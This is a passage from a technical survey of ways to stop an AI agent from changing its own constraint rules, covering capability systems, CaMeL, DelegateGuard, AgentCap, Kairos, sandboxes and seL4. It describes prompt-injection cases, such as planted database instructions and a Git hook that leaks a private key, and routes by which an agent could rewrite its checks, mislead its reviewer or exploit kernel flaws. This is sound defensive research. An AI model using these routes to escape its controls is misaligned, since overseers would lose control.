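*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

To test whether a change narrows a policy, a solver such as Z3 searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If it proves that there is none, the change is a narrowing.

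Suppose the old rules let an agent send one to ten files at a time to Ana or Ben, and a draft would let it send one to fifteen files at a time to Ana only. The draft allows fewer combinations of recipient and number of files (15 instead of 20), but it still fails because it would let the agent send Ana eleven files, which the old rules don't allow. The draft would pass if it kept the limit of ten.

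The comparison has to cover what the rules allow, because the length of the file doesn't show how strict they are. Removing an allow rule narrows access, but removing a deny rule can widen it. In Claude Code, even adding a line to the deny list can widen access if the line makes an exception to an earlier rule.

As long as each automatic change passes the test, the allowed set can only shrink between approved expansions. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. The guarantee also holds only if the tools, and any scripts they run, stay the same.

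Removing permissions can be dangerous, because some calls protect people. Shi and colleagues write that "Narrowing is safe, since it only removes permissions," but this assumes that the only danger is a call that should have been blocked. Suppose rules.toml allows a tool that writes to the security log and one that shuts down a running job. A draft that removes both tools passes the test, and the installer accepts it automatically. An agent that relies on these tools can then no longer record its actions or stop a faulty job.

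When a restrictive managed setting contains an invalid value, Claude Code usually applies the strictest value. It doesn't do this for the setting that disables all hooks, because that would also disable the organization's own hooks.

Narrowing a policy can also leave only the wrong option. In the email example, the policy first allows Slack posts to anyone, and the model then limits them to the name the agent looked up. If an attacker had changed that name, the attacker would be the only permitted recipient. The narrowed policy would still pass the test because the original policy already allowed posts to the attacker.

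Too many restrictions can also lead people to loosen the rules, as happened with Bosch and Bell Main. An attacker who can get a model to propose useless restrictions might create the same pressure on purpose.

A better test has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Let *M* be the set of calls that must always remain possible, such as writing to the log and shutting down a job. The installer accepts a draft without signatures only if

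*M* ⊆ *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The draft that removes the logging and shutdown tools now fails. People have to choose *M* and will probably forget something, so the installer should keep the previous version and report every automatic change. It should also require two signatures for all changes to *M*, including changes that shrink it, because a smaller *M* would let later drafts remove more safeguards.

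## What do capability systems guarantee that access lists do not?

Capability systems guarantee that a program can use an object only if it created the object or received it from something that already had access. With access lists, a program can name any file, and the operating system checks whether the program's user account may open it. So if the administrator of the example installation overlooks a file that affects the verdict, the agent may be able to write to it. In a capability system, the agent can't use an overlooked file, because nobody gave the agent a reference to it.

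Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that can each copy a file, cp and cat. cp receives two file names as text and has to use the rights of the user who ran it to open the files. Because the user could type any name, cp needs access to every file the user can read or write. cat can do the same job with two files that the user's shell has already opened. The shell passes it two file descriptors, numbers that stand for open files and work only within cat's process. On ordinary systems, cat also runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them for this job.

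Rights that a program has simply because of whose account it runs under are called ambient authority. The object-capability model does away with them.

### Where a new reference can come from

In this model, running programs, files and devices are all objects and affect each other only by sending messages. To send a message to an object, a program must hold an unforgeable reference to it, which is a capability in Hardy's sense. Data works differently, because a program can obtain any number, even somebody's private key, by working it out.

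A program can get a reference in three ways:

- It starts with references that its creator chose from the creator's own.
- When it creates a new object, it receives the only reference to that object.
- Another object sends it one. If Alice has references to both Bob and Carol, she can send Bob her reference to Carol.

Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The operating systems KeyKOS and EROS are built on the capability model, as is seL4, a small kernel with computer-checked proofs.

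The guarantee follows from these rules. Divide all objects into a group *U*, which contains the agent, and a group *P*, which contains rules.toml, the matcher and the hook. Suppose that at the start no object in either group holds a reference to an object in the other. Then no step can create such a reference:

- If Alice sends Bob a reference to Carol, she must already hold references to both, so all three are in the same group.
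- A new object belongs to its creator's group and starts only with references from that group.
- Giving up a reference doesn't create one.

The groups therefore stay separate forever, whatever the agent's code does. Objects affect each other only through messages, so the agent has neither permission nor authority over anything in *P*.

The condition has to rule out references in both directions. If no chain of references leads from the agent to the matcher, neither the agent nor anything it can reach is able to create one. But another program that holds references to both could still give either one a reference to the other.

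### The example installation without ambient authority

Complete separation would make the agent useless, because it has to send requests to the harness and get results back. So at least one object must have references on both sides. Call it the gate, and suppose that the agent starts with references to only four things:

- the workspace
- the summary
- the gate
- a read-only version of rules.toml, which is an intermediary that answers questions about the file and ignores all other messages

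The gate can use the matcher and the hook. A separate installer holds the only reference that allows writing to rules.toml, and the agent has no reference to the installer.

The agent can now get write access only if the gate or the installer passes on a reference it shouldn't. To rule this out, a reviewer has to read the code of those two programs and of anything else they share protected references with, but doesn't have to predict what the agent will do or examine the scripts it writes. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, this is a partially behavioral bound, and it depends on the behavior of a few small programs.

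One shared writable object can undo this. If the hook's helper stays in the workspace, the agent can change the verdict by rewriting the helper, even without a reference to the hook. In the proof, the helper would have to belong to both groups.

A helper program that grants too much access is just as bad. If the formatter holds a permanent write reference to rules.toml and writes whatever the agent sends it, the agent has authority over the file, as with Hardy's compiler. A program that hands out a whole folder when it should hand out one file causes a similar problem, because the folder may also contain rules.toml.

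Capabilities don't stop an agent from influencing its rules through the reviewer. In the capability model, a screen or a keyboard is a device connected to an outside world that the model doesn't cover. The agent's summary reaches the reviewer through the screen, and the reviewer's decision comes back through the keyboard.

### Running untrusted code, and taking access back

Access lists make it hard to run a program from someone you don't trust on data you want to keep private. This is the confinement problem, which Butler Lampson described in 1973. Miller and Shapiro compare the capability solution to buying a pocket calculator. You may not trust the manufacturer, but you can see that the calculator has no wires coming out of it.

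In software, the manufacturer supplies only code, which contains no references, and the customer supplies all the references that the running program starts with. The program can therefore reach only what the customer gave it. The customer loses this guarantee if the manufacturer offers a program that is already running, because the customer can't see what it is connected to.

A harness could run the project's tests in the same way. It would load the test code from the workspace and give it two references, one to a copy of the project and one to a place for the results. The agent could rewrite the tests as it liked, but they could not reach the matcher.

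An owner can revoke access with a forwarding object, a method David Redell described in 1974. Suppose a user wants to let an agent work in a folder for an hour. The user gives the agent a reference to a forwarder, which passes every message on to the folder, rather than a reference to the folder itself. The user keeps a switch that stops the forwarder. If the agent has shared its reference with a sub-agent, both lose access at the same moment when the user stops the forwarder.

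Miller and Shapiro point out that this simple version fails if the folder returns a direct reference to itself. It also cannot take back anything the agent has already copied.

### Three myths about capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reply to three common claims about capability systems.

*Access lists and capabilities are equivalent.* This seems to follow from the access matrix, where an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. Miller and colleagues answer that the matrix is only a snapshot. The systems differ in how programs refer to things and how rights change:

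| | Access lists in practice | Object capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does naming an object always bring the right to use it? | no | yes |
| Can a program create new subjects with their own rights? | no | yes |
| Does a program choose which right it is using? | no | yes |
| Must a program have access to another before giving it a right? | depends on the system | yes |

An access list has to name the subjects it covers, which is difficult when programs constantly start and stop. Administrators therefore write lists for user accounts, and every program a user runs gets the same rights. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate subject. The sandboxes that coding agents use today limit individual programs, so the practical difference is now smaller.

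Much of the support for the claim that capability systems cannot confine a program comes from an argument Earl Boebert published in 1984. In his example, a program with secret data may read a public storage area but not write to it, so that it can't leak the data. A second program, which may write to the area, stores its write capability there as if it were ordinary data. The first program reads the capability and can then write its secrets into the public area.

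The argument is correct for systems in which capabilities are just strings of data. But nearly all capability systems use separate operations to pass data and capabilities. If the program with the secrets can read only data from the public area, it can't pick up the capability. Researchers have formally verified that systems with this separation can enforce confinement.

Nobody can take a capability back, because the holder keeps the reference. But a forwarder can make the reference useless, which is normally what the owner wants.

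Miller and colleagues think the confinement and revocation myths come from comparing capabilities to keys, which people can copy and give to anyone. Both claims are true of keys, and the confinement claim is also true of SPKI, a system of signed certificates that holders can pass to anyone. It is therefore worth checking which kind of capability a product for AI agents uses.

### Objections that remain

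An investigator may need to know who has access to a compromised file. An access list records direct access in one place, whereas capabilities are scattered among the programs that hold them. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert raised this objection to capabilities in 1984 and proposed keeping a list of everyone with permission. Miller and Shapiro reply that such a list would omit anyone who has access through a forwarder, so careful users would make it less accurate by using forwarders. That is a good argument against relying on the list, but it leaves the investigator without an answer.

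Existing software is another problem, because programs like cp open files by name and stop working without ambient authority. Unix file descriptors are close to capabilities, but Miller and colleagues note that an access list controls the channels through which processes send descriptors to each other. Capsicum, introduced by Robert Watson and colleagues in 2010 and now part of the FreeBSD operating system, is a practical compromise. A program can first open the files it needs and then enter a mode in which it can no longer open files through the system's global names. After that, it has to use the descriptors it holds or receives. Developers can convert one program at a time, though each may need some rewriting.

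The guarantee also covers only communication through messages. Programs with no references to each other might still communicate through a covert channel, for example if one varies how heavily it loads the processor and the other measures the delay. Covert channels are a serious problem for keeping secrets but matter less for a constraint file, because the matcher doesn't measure processor load. But if a hook has a time limit and fails open, a slow machine could cause it to allow an action it would otherwise have refused.

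A program can hold the capabilities it needs and still use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. A program that tries each of its capabilities until one works can become a confused deputy, even though it can tell them apart. An agent that serves two merchants may pay the wrong one, but if it holds references to only those two accounts, it can't pay anyone else.

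### Agents that write capability-safe code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach closest to the original model. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in a restricted form of the language Scala instead of calling tools directly. Access to a file or to the network is an ordinary variable in these programs, and the compiler works out which of these variables each piece of code can use. If a program uses one that it shouldn't, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

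Suppose an agent has to summarize confidential contracts. TACIT gives it each contract in a sealed container. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but only one that holds no capabilities and so can't write a file or send a message. The result comes back in another sealed container. The agent can compare and summarize the contracts this way, but it can't read or leak them. A separate language model, which has no tools and must not retain its input, writes the summary.

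Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's model may be fully hostile, which is also the right assumption for a constraint file. They report no significant loss in task performance. But they have to trust the compiler, the capability library and the runtime system, and a compiler is much larger than the small mechanism Anderson wanted.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a defense against prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to Julie.

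1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and sends the result to Julie.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these tags against a security policy before each tool call.

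An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program. If the program contains a choice, such as emailing Julie only if the notes mention a deadline, the notes can affect which branch runs but can't create a new one.

The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan everything before it receives any data. If the notes are in an unexpected place, an ordinary agent can look elsewhere, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes code for that.

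Estimates of how much CaMeL's protection reduces task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an AgentDojo test of CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw is a competing system, and the test required adapting CaMeL's code, so CaMeL may do better in its original setup.

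Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, tested it in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. More capable models seem to plan ahead better, so this loss may continue to shrink.

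They also found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In their example, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The database contains a planted instruction. The coordinator treats the instruction as untrusted data but includes it in the message to the notification agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model reads the instruction and adds an email to an outside address.

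This resembles Boebert's argument, in which a capability travels through a channel meant for data, except that here data travels through a channel meant for instructions. Multi-CaMeL, an extension by Peters-Gill and colleagues, uses a similar repair. Each agent sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They ran 949 attacks against each of the five models:

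| | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| no CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used this weakness. The averages combine very different results for each model. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The current interpreter also misses some indirect dependencies, where an untrusted condition determines a value without being copied into it, so the program does not fully provide the guarantee that the design does.

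CaMeL's "capabilities" are tags that limit where a piece of data may go, not capabilities in the strict sense, which give their holder the right to use something. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any security policies, so their results measure the fixed plan and not the tags.

CaMeL also addresses a different threat. It prevents planted text from changing the plan but relies on the privileged model to write a harmless plan. If that model included a step that edits rules.toml, only the security policy could block that step.

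### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* controls what agents can do with rights they pass to each other. When a user starts a task, a trusted program called the adapter creates a grant,

*G* = (*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*)

where *h* is the agent that holds it, *p* the purpose, *L* the kinds of data it may handle, *O* the permitted operations and *S* the permitted destinations. The number *d* limits how many times agents can pass the right on, and *r* records whether someone has revoked it.

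An agent that delegates part of its task can create a new grant *G*′ only if *p*′ is the same purpose or part of it, and

*L*′ ⊆ *L*, *O*′ ⊆ *O*, *S*′ ⊆ *S*, *d*′ < *d*.

Rights can therefore only shrink as agents pass them on. If the user cancels the task, the monitor refuses all further actions under the original grant and every grant derived from it.

In the basic test, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. The paper acknowledges that any correct implementation would do so, because each attack asked for something outside the grant. A longer test had agents based on a small open model work through five kinds of office tasks:

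| | Attacked tasks that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no protection | 38 of 45 | not reported |
| DelegateGuard | 9 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent's legitimate job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. The paper proves that a monitor of this kind can't prevent such leaks. Because it doesn't check the content of messages, it can't allow a harmless comment without also allowing one that contains a secret. The same reasoning applies to the reviewer in the example installation, because a monitor that lets the agent write an honest summary will also let it write a misleading one.

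In another test, with 26 attacks that mostly stayed within the agents' rights, DelegateGuard and a simple list of permitted destinations each let three leaks through. DelegateGuard did better in cases that such a list can't express. It blocked all ten attempts to act after a task was canceled or to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination, while the list allowed all ten.

All of this assumes that the adapter creates the right grant. In a test that added one convenient outside address to the permitted destinations, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded. The monitor worked correctly in every case, but it was enforcing a bad policy.

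DelegateGuard's capabilities are partly strict. Agents can't forge them, and every right comes from an earlier one, much as in the connectivity rule. But an agent still names the destination separately from the right to use it, whereas a strict capability combines the two. The monitor looks up both in a central table, which gives an investigator a single place to see who has which rights.

### AgentCap

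*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further in limiting how long a right lasts. When the agent asks to use a tool, the system gives it a signed token. In the paper's example policy for a bank, a token for sending money is valid for one payment within 30 seconds.

Before issuing a token, a policy engine checks conditions such as whether the stated purpose is permitted and whether the agent has completed the required earlier steps. It also checks where important values came from. For example, it does not issue the token if the recipient of a payment appears only in an untrusted document and not in the user's request. A separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs.

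Each agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% after every refusal or abnormal result. The system revokes the agent's write permission after two such events in a row and all its remaining rights after three.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions:

| | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Loss in harmless tasks completed |
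| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 2.0 points |

These losses are smaller than the average loss of 21.6 points that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for CaMeL on maintenance tasks, although the models and tasks differ. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentCap completed 78% of harmless tasks, compared with 68% for Progent, in which a model drafts a policy for each task.

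Each figure comes from a single run, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao haven't yet tested attackers who adapt to the system. They wrote the policies by hand from the tools and the benchmark's own user tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. A real operator wouldn't know the tasks so precisely in advance. Some attacks still succeeded because the policy didn't protect an important value or didn't mark a source as untrusted. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

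AgentCap's tokens are unforgeable and name a specific action and resource. When one agent passes a right to another, the right can't grow. But an agent can ask for a token without already holding a reference, and the policy engine issues the token to any agent that meets the conditions. In the object-capability model, the engine would be an object that is connected to every tool and readily shares that access. An agent's reach therefore depends on everything the policy would ever approve, and the tokens it currently holds show little of that reach.

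| System | What it calls a capability | Strict sense? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TACIT | a variable that gives access to a resource | mostly, though it allows global capabilities because the compiler tracks them |
| CaMeL | a tag that limits where data may go | no |
| DelegateGuard | an entry in the monitor's table, tied to one agent | partly |
| AgentCap | a signed token that the policy engine issues on request | partly, mainly when agents delegate |

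An operator could protect rules.toml with either DelegateGuard or AgentCap by never granting write access to it. But like an ordinary harness, both check only the calls that go through them, so the operating system still has to limit what the agent's scripts can reach.

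## Which architectures give an invariant, and what does each one assume?

An invariant is a property that stays true whatever the untrusted program does, as long as the stated assumptions hold. For the example installation, the useful invariant is that nothing the agent does can change rules.toml or the software that applies it. A file permission under the agent's own account doesn't provide this, and harness rules provide it only for an agent that can't run its own code. Sandboxes, separate accounts, separate machines and verified kernels can provide it, but each relies on different assumptions.

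### File permissions and harness rules

If a developer creates rules.toml, marks it read-only and runs the agent under the same account, the agent can make the file writable again because it has the owner's permissions. The read-only setting may prevent accidental edits, but it doesn't guarantee that a hostile agent can't change the file.

Harness rules are stronger if the agent can't alter the harness. The invariant is then that no tool call the matcher rejects reaches its tool. This may be enough for a customer-service agent that can only look up orders and send replies, because the matcher checks every action the agent takes.

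Monitoring tool calls isn't enough for a coding agent, whose scripts can act without further tool calls. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, point out that a monitor of tool calls meets Anderson's "always invoked" requirement only if the deployment offers no other way to act, which the monitor can't ensure. A script running under the account that owns the harness can also rewrite the matcher, and then the invariant for tool calls fails too.

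### Discretionary and mandatory protection

*Access Control Fundamentals* calls a system discretionary if untrusted programs can change its access settings. Ordinary Unix permissions are discretionary because any program the owner runs can change them. In a mandatory system, only trusted administrators using trusted software can change the settings. A discretionary system protects programs from one another as long as they all behave well, but a mandatory system is meant to achieve its security goals even if all software outside the trusted computing base is malicious.

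Mandatory access control systems label every program and file, and administrators use these labels to set which programs may read or write which files. Administrators also decide what label a new file gets and when a label changes. This helps with Tripunitara and Li's problem of a configuration file that somebody deletes and recreates. If the agent creates a new rules.toml, the system can label it "untrusted", and the harness can reject rules from untrusted files.

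### Biba's integrity rule

In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed a rule for labels that express how trustworthy a program or file is. Let *i*(*x*) be the integrity level of *x*, with higher numbers for more trustworthy things. In the strict version, a program *s* may

- write a file *f* only if *i*(*f*) ≤ *i*(*s*)
- read a file *f* only if *i*(*f*) ≥ *i*(*s*)

The condition on writing protects trusted files from less trusted programs. The condition on reading exists because a program that reads bad data may then write bad data elsewhere.

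Under these two conditions, every arrow in the influence graph leads to something at the same level or a lower one. If rules.toml has a higher level than the agent, no chain of programs and files can lead from the agent to it, so Biba's rule limits the agent's authority as well as its permissions.

But an agent at a high level could never read a web page. Biba's low-water-mark variant lets a program read anything and then lowers its level to match:

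*i*(*s*) ← min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*f*))

Suppose trusted things have level 1 and untrusted things have level 0. A coding agent starts at level 1 and may edit the level 1 script that publishes the company's software.

| What the agent does | Its level afterward | May it edit the script? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| starts work | 1 | yes |
| reads the project's own documentation | 1 | yes |
| reads a bug report from a stranger | 0 | no |
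| writes a draft reply at level 0 | 0 | no |

The bug report may contain a planted instruction, and nobody can reliably tell whether the model has followed it. If the agent kept its right to edit the script, the stranger might be able to change the script through the agent. The rule prevents this without anyone having to judge the text.

Because the agent's level never rises again during the session, the agent soon loses most of its useful rights. Hempel and colleagues expect that if a monitor labeled each action with the labels of everything the agent had already read, it would hold up nearly all actions after the first untrusted read. An organization could instead use one agent to read bug reports and another to edit the script. But whatever the first agent passes to the second must go through a trusted check, like Clark and Wilson's certified procedures, or the second agent's level drops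 as well.

In the example installation, the low-water-mark rule would also apply to the reviewer's programs. A session that displayed the agent's summary could no longer write to rules.toml. This would block the reviewer route inside the computer, but a person could still read the summary in one session and edit the file in another.

The matcher also needs an exception, because it has to read requests that the agent wrote. A strict system would forbid these reads, and a low-water-mark system would demote the matcher after the first request. Noninterference had the same difficulty. The exception is safe only if someone has established that the matcher handles every possible request correctly.

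*Access Control Fundamentals* describes a similar rule for files, in which a trusted file becomes untrusted when an untrusted program modifies it. For rules.toml, refusing the write is better. Marking the file untrusted would prevent the agent from passing off its own rules as trusted, but the agent could still leave the harness without any trusted rules.

### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox checks system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or a network connection. A script can bypass the harness's editing tool, but it still needs a system call to open a file. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits on Codex also cover the programs it starts, such as Git, package managers and test runners.

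On a Mac, Codex runs each command under Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that checks a program's actions against a profile, which Codex supplies for the chosen sandbox mode. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap and seccomp. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, where some folders are writable, some are read-only and others may be missing. Seccomp lets the kernel, the core of the operating system, block system calls that a filter doesn't allow. Programs that the command starts inherit these restrictions.

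A read-only mount makes a whole folder read-only inside the sandbox. It is stronger than a read-only file because the agent can't remove it from inside a properly configured sandbox. The invariant is that neither the agent's commands nor anything they start can write outside the permitted folders. By default, Codex lets them write to the current project, except for a few protected paths, and to temporary folders. An administrator can therefore protect rules.toml and the enforcement software by keeping them outside these folders.

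The sandbox's protection depends on the kernel, the program that sets up the sandbox (bubblewrap), and the settings that define it. Codex uses the first copy of bubblewrap it finds in the folders listed in PATH, so an administrator should make sure that sandboxed commands can't write to any of those folders. The sandbox may fail to start inside a container that blocks the kernel features it needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. The agent can then reach everything in the container, including Codex's login credentials, so rules.toml has to be kept outside the container or made read-only from outside it.

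Trusting the kernel is a substantial assumption. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found critical flaws in widely used operating systems. If an agent can exploit such a flaw in the kernel of the machine it runs on, the sandbox no longer limits it.

Some influence remains even if the sandbox works perfectly. Codex can ask for approval to run a command outside it, so the limit again depends on the reviewer. A user can prevent this by keeping the sandbox on and turning approval requests off, but then tasks that need more access will fail. Programs outside the sandbox may also run files that the agent has changed, or accept requests from it through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Codex turns network access off by default. If the user enables it together with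 Codex's network proxy, commands can use only listed local sockets, and OpenAI labels the setting that removes this limit as dangerous.

### Another account or another machine

An administrator can also run the agent under its own account and make a different account the owner of rules.toml and the enforcement software. The agent then can't write to these files or change their access settings, because it doesn't own them. Unix permissions are still discretionary, but the discretion belongs to the other account. The files' parent folders need the same protection.

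This arrangement relies on the kernel and on every program that runs as root, including sudo. On a machine with sudo's library flaw, a separate account might not have protected the rules. The agent can also misdirect a trusted program that has permission to write to rules.toml, such as the formatter.

If enforcement runs on another machine, it no longer depends on the agent's own kernel. Suppose an agent works with a company's customer database. A second machine, the gateway, holds the database password, rules.toml and the matcher, and the agent sends it requests over the network. Even if the agent gains full control of its own machine, it can still only send requests to the gateway. To change the rules, it would have to exploit a flaw in the gateway's software or work through another machine or a person.

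This works only if the gateway is the agent's sole route to the database. If the agent's machine has a copy of the password and the network allows a direct connection, the agent can bypass the gateway and its rules. The gateway also can't protect files on the agent's own machine, so that machine should contain only copies the company can accept losing.

The cloud version of Codex also limits what the agent can access. It runs the agent in a container managed by OpenAI, away from the user's computer. Setup programs can use the network and any stored passwords. The service removes the passwords before the agent starts, so the agent can't leak them unless a setup program left a copy behind. The agent works offline unless the user enables internet access.

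### Kairos

Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues presented in October 2026, puts the monitor on a host computer and the agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can affect the outside world through three channels: the user's working folder, the network and the user's terminal. Tool calls and the agent's own scripts produce the same kinds of file operations and network requests, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish between them.

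The design gives three guarantees, even if the agent is fully hostile:

1. Every effect on the outside world passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees assume that the host, the virtual machine software and the monitor work correctly, and that there are no other channels. Traffic to the company that runs the model passes freely, so the user also has to trust that company not to collude with an attacker. Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels, attacks that only make the system unavailable, and harm from the text of the agent's answers. The last exclusion matters for a constraint file because it covers misleading summaries.

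An operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations. The monitor refuses any effect the policy forbids. It releases an effect if the values that determine it, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and the policy allows its data to go to its destination. It defers every other decision to a separate language model or a person, neither of which can override a refusal.

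Deferral lets the agent keep working while its effects are on hold. The monitor puts file changes in a copy that only the agent can see. It holds back network requests that would change something and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the request has to be approved or blocked before it is sent.

In one example, a web guide leads an agent to install a Git hook. This could be a normal part of setting up a project, so the monitor defers the decision. When the agent later commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The monitor blocks this request under the policy. The reviewing model then rejects the hook based on this evidence of what it does, so the hook never reaches the user's folder.

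Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo and two related benchmarks. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and in AutoDojo an attacker rewrites failed attacks.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, without → with Kairos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
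| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

The figures without Kairos on AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the benchmarks' creators. On AgentDojo, CaMeL let 0.2% of attacks succeed but completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks. When Kairos refused every deferred effect, it stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. Most of the protection therefore came from the policy, while deferral and the reviewing model let the agent complete more harmless tasks. Under attack, agents completed 37.1% of AgentDyn tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it, because later steps often depended on effects that were on hold.

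These tests didn't involve the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so Hempel and colleagues connected the monitor through an adapter. The results therefore measure how well the policy and the reviewing model choose, while the argument for the three guarantees rests on the design. Each configuration ran only once. In the attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo, the task told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewing model treated the document's instructions as the user's.

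Hempel and colleagues measured a delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request on the real system. Calls to the reviewing model increased the amount of text models had to process by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack.

The choices are much easier for a constraint file than for ordinary work. An operator can keep rules.toml out of the working folder or add a policy rule that refuses every write to it. Protection then doesn't depend on the reviewing model, only on the three guarantees. Like any monitor at this boundary, though, Kairos can detect file operations but not the purpose of a tool call, so some rules are easier to express in the harness.

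### A formally verified kernel

Every design so far relies on a kernel or similar software that may contain unknown flaws. seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only a few basic services such as memory management and passing messages between programs. A program can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) gives a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C code enforces access policies.

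To write a policy, people divide the system into components and list the authority that each has over the others. For the example installation, it might contain these entries:

| Component | Authority | Over what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agent | read, write | workspace |
| agent | send | request channel |
| harness | receive | request channel |
| harness | read | rules |
| installer | read, write | rules |

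Let *p* be the policy and *s* the state of the system. Let *A*(*s*) be all the authority that exists in that state, for example through capabilities or shared memory. The state *refines* the policy if

*A*(*s*) ⊆ *p*

and if *p* meets certain conditions for the component that is currently running. Suppose this component calls the kernel, and the call changes the state from *s* to *s*′. Let *integrity*(*p*, *s*, *s*′) mean that every change between the two states is one that *p* allows this component to make. The two theorems are then

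- **Integrity:** *refines*(*s*, *p*) ⇒ *integrity*(*p*, *s*, *s*′)
- **Authority confinement:** *refines*(*s*, *p*) ⇒ *refines*(*s*′, *p*)

The integrity theorem limits what one call can change. The authority confinement theorem ensures that the new state still refines the policy, so both theorems apply to the next call. If the system starts in a state that refines the policy, the agent can therefore never write to the rules directly, however many calls it makes. The policy is much like the influence graph, and comes with a proof that the kernel allows no writes beyond those in the graph.

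The conditions on the policy exclude some designs. The running component can't have full control over another component, and two components can't share a channel that carries capabilities unless each fully controls the other (Brecknell, 2022, *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*). The agent's request channel must therefore carry only data. The same separation of data from capabilities was the answer to Boebert's argument against capability systems.

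Sewell and colleagues had twice tried to prove that seL4 follows the take-grant model. These attempts ran into difficulties because one kernel call can involve several take-grant steps, and an earlier step may undo the conditions for a later one. They avoided the problem by comparing each state with a fixed policy. The resulting proof took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines, on top of an earlier proof that the kernel meets its specification.

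The agent doesn't have to be a small or verified program. In Sewell and colleagues' example, one untrusted component is a complete copy of Linux. An operator could run a coding agent and all its tools in such a component, and the theorems would limit what the whole component can change.

But the theorems don't cover what trusted components do with their authority. The policy allows the agent to send a message to the harness, and a flawed harness may respond by running a forbidden command. The policy also allows the installer to write new rules, good or bad. seL4 manages memory but doesn't provide files, so if rules.toml is a file, the program that stores it must be trustworthy too.

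### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that the proofs take for granted:

- The hardware works according to its specification.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm processors are correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, such as some network cards, are absent or don't overwrite anything they shouldn't.

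For some processors, the list doesn't include the compiler, because an automatic tool checks that the compiled kernel matches the C code. This protects the kernel itself against Thompson's attack, as long as the checking tools are sound.

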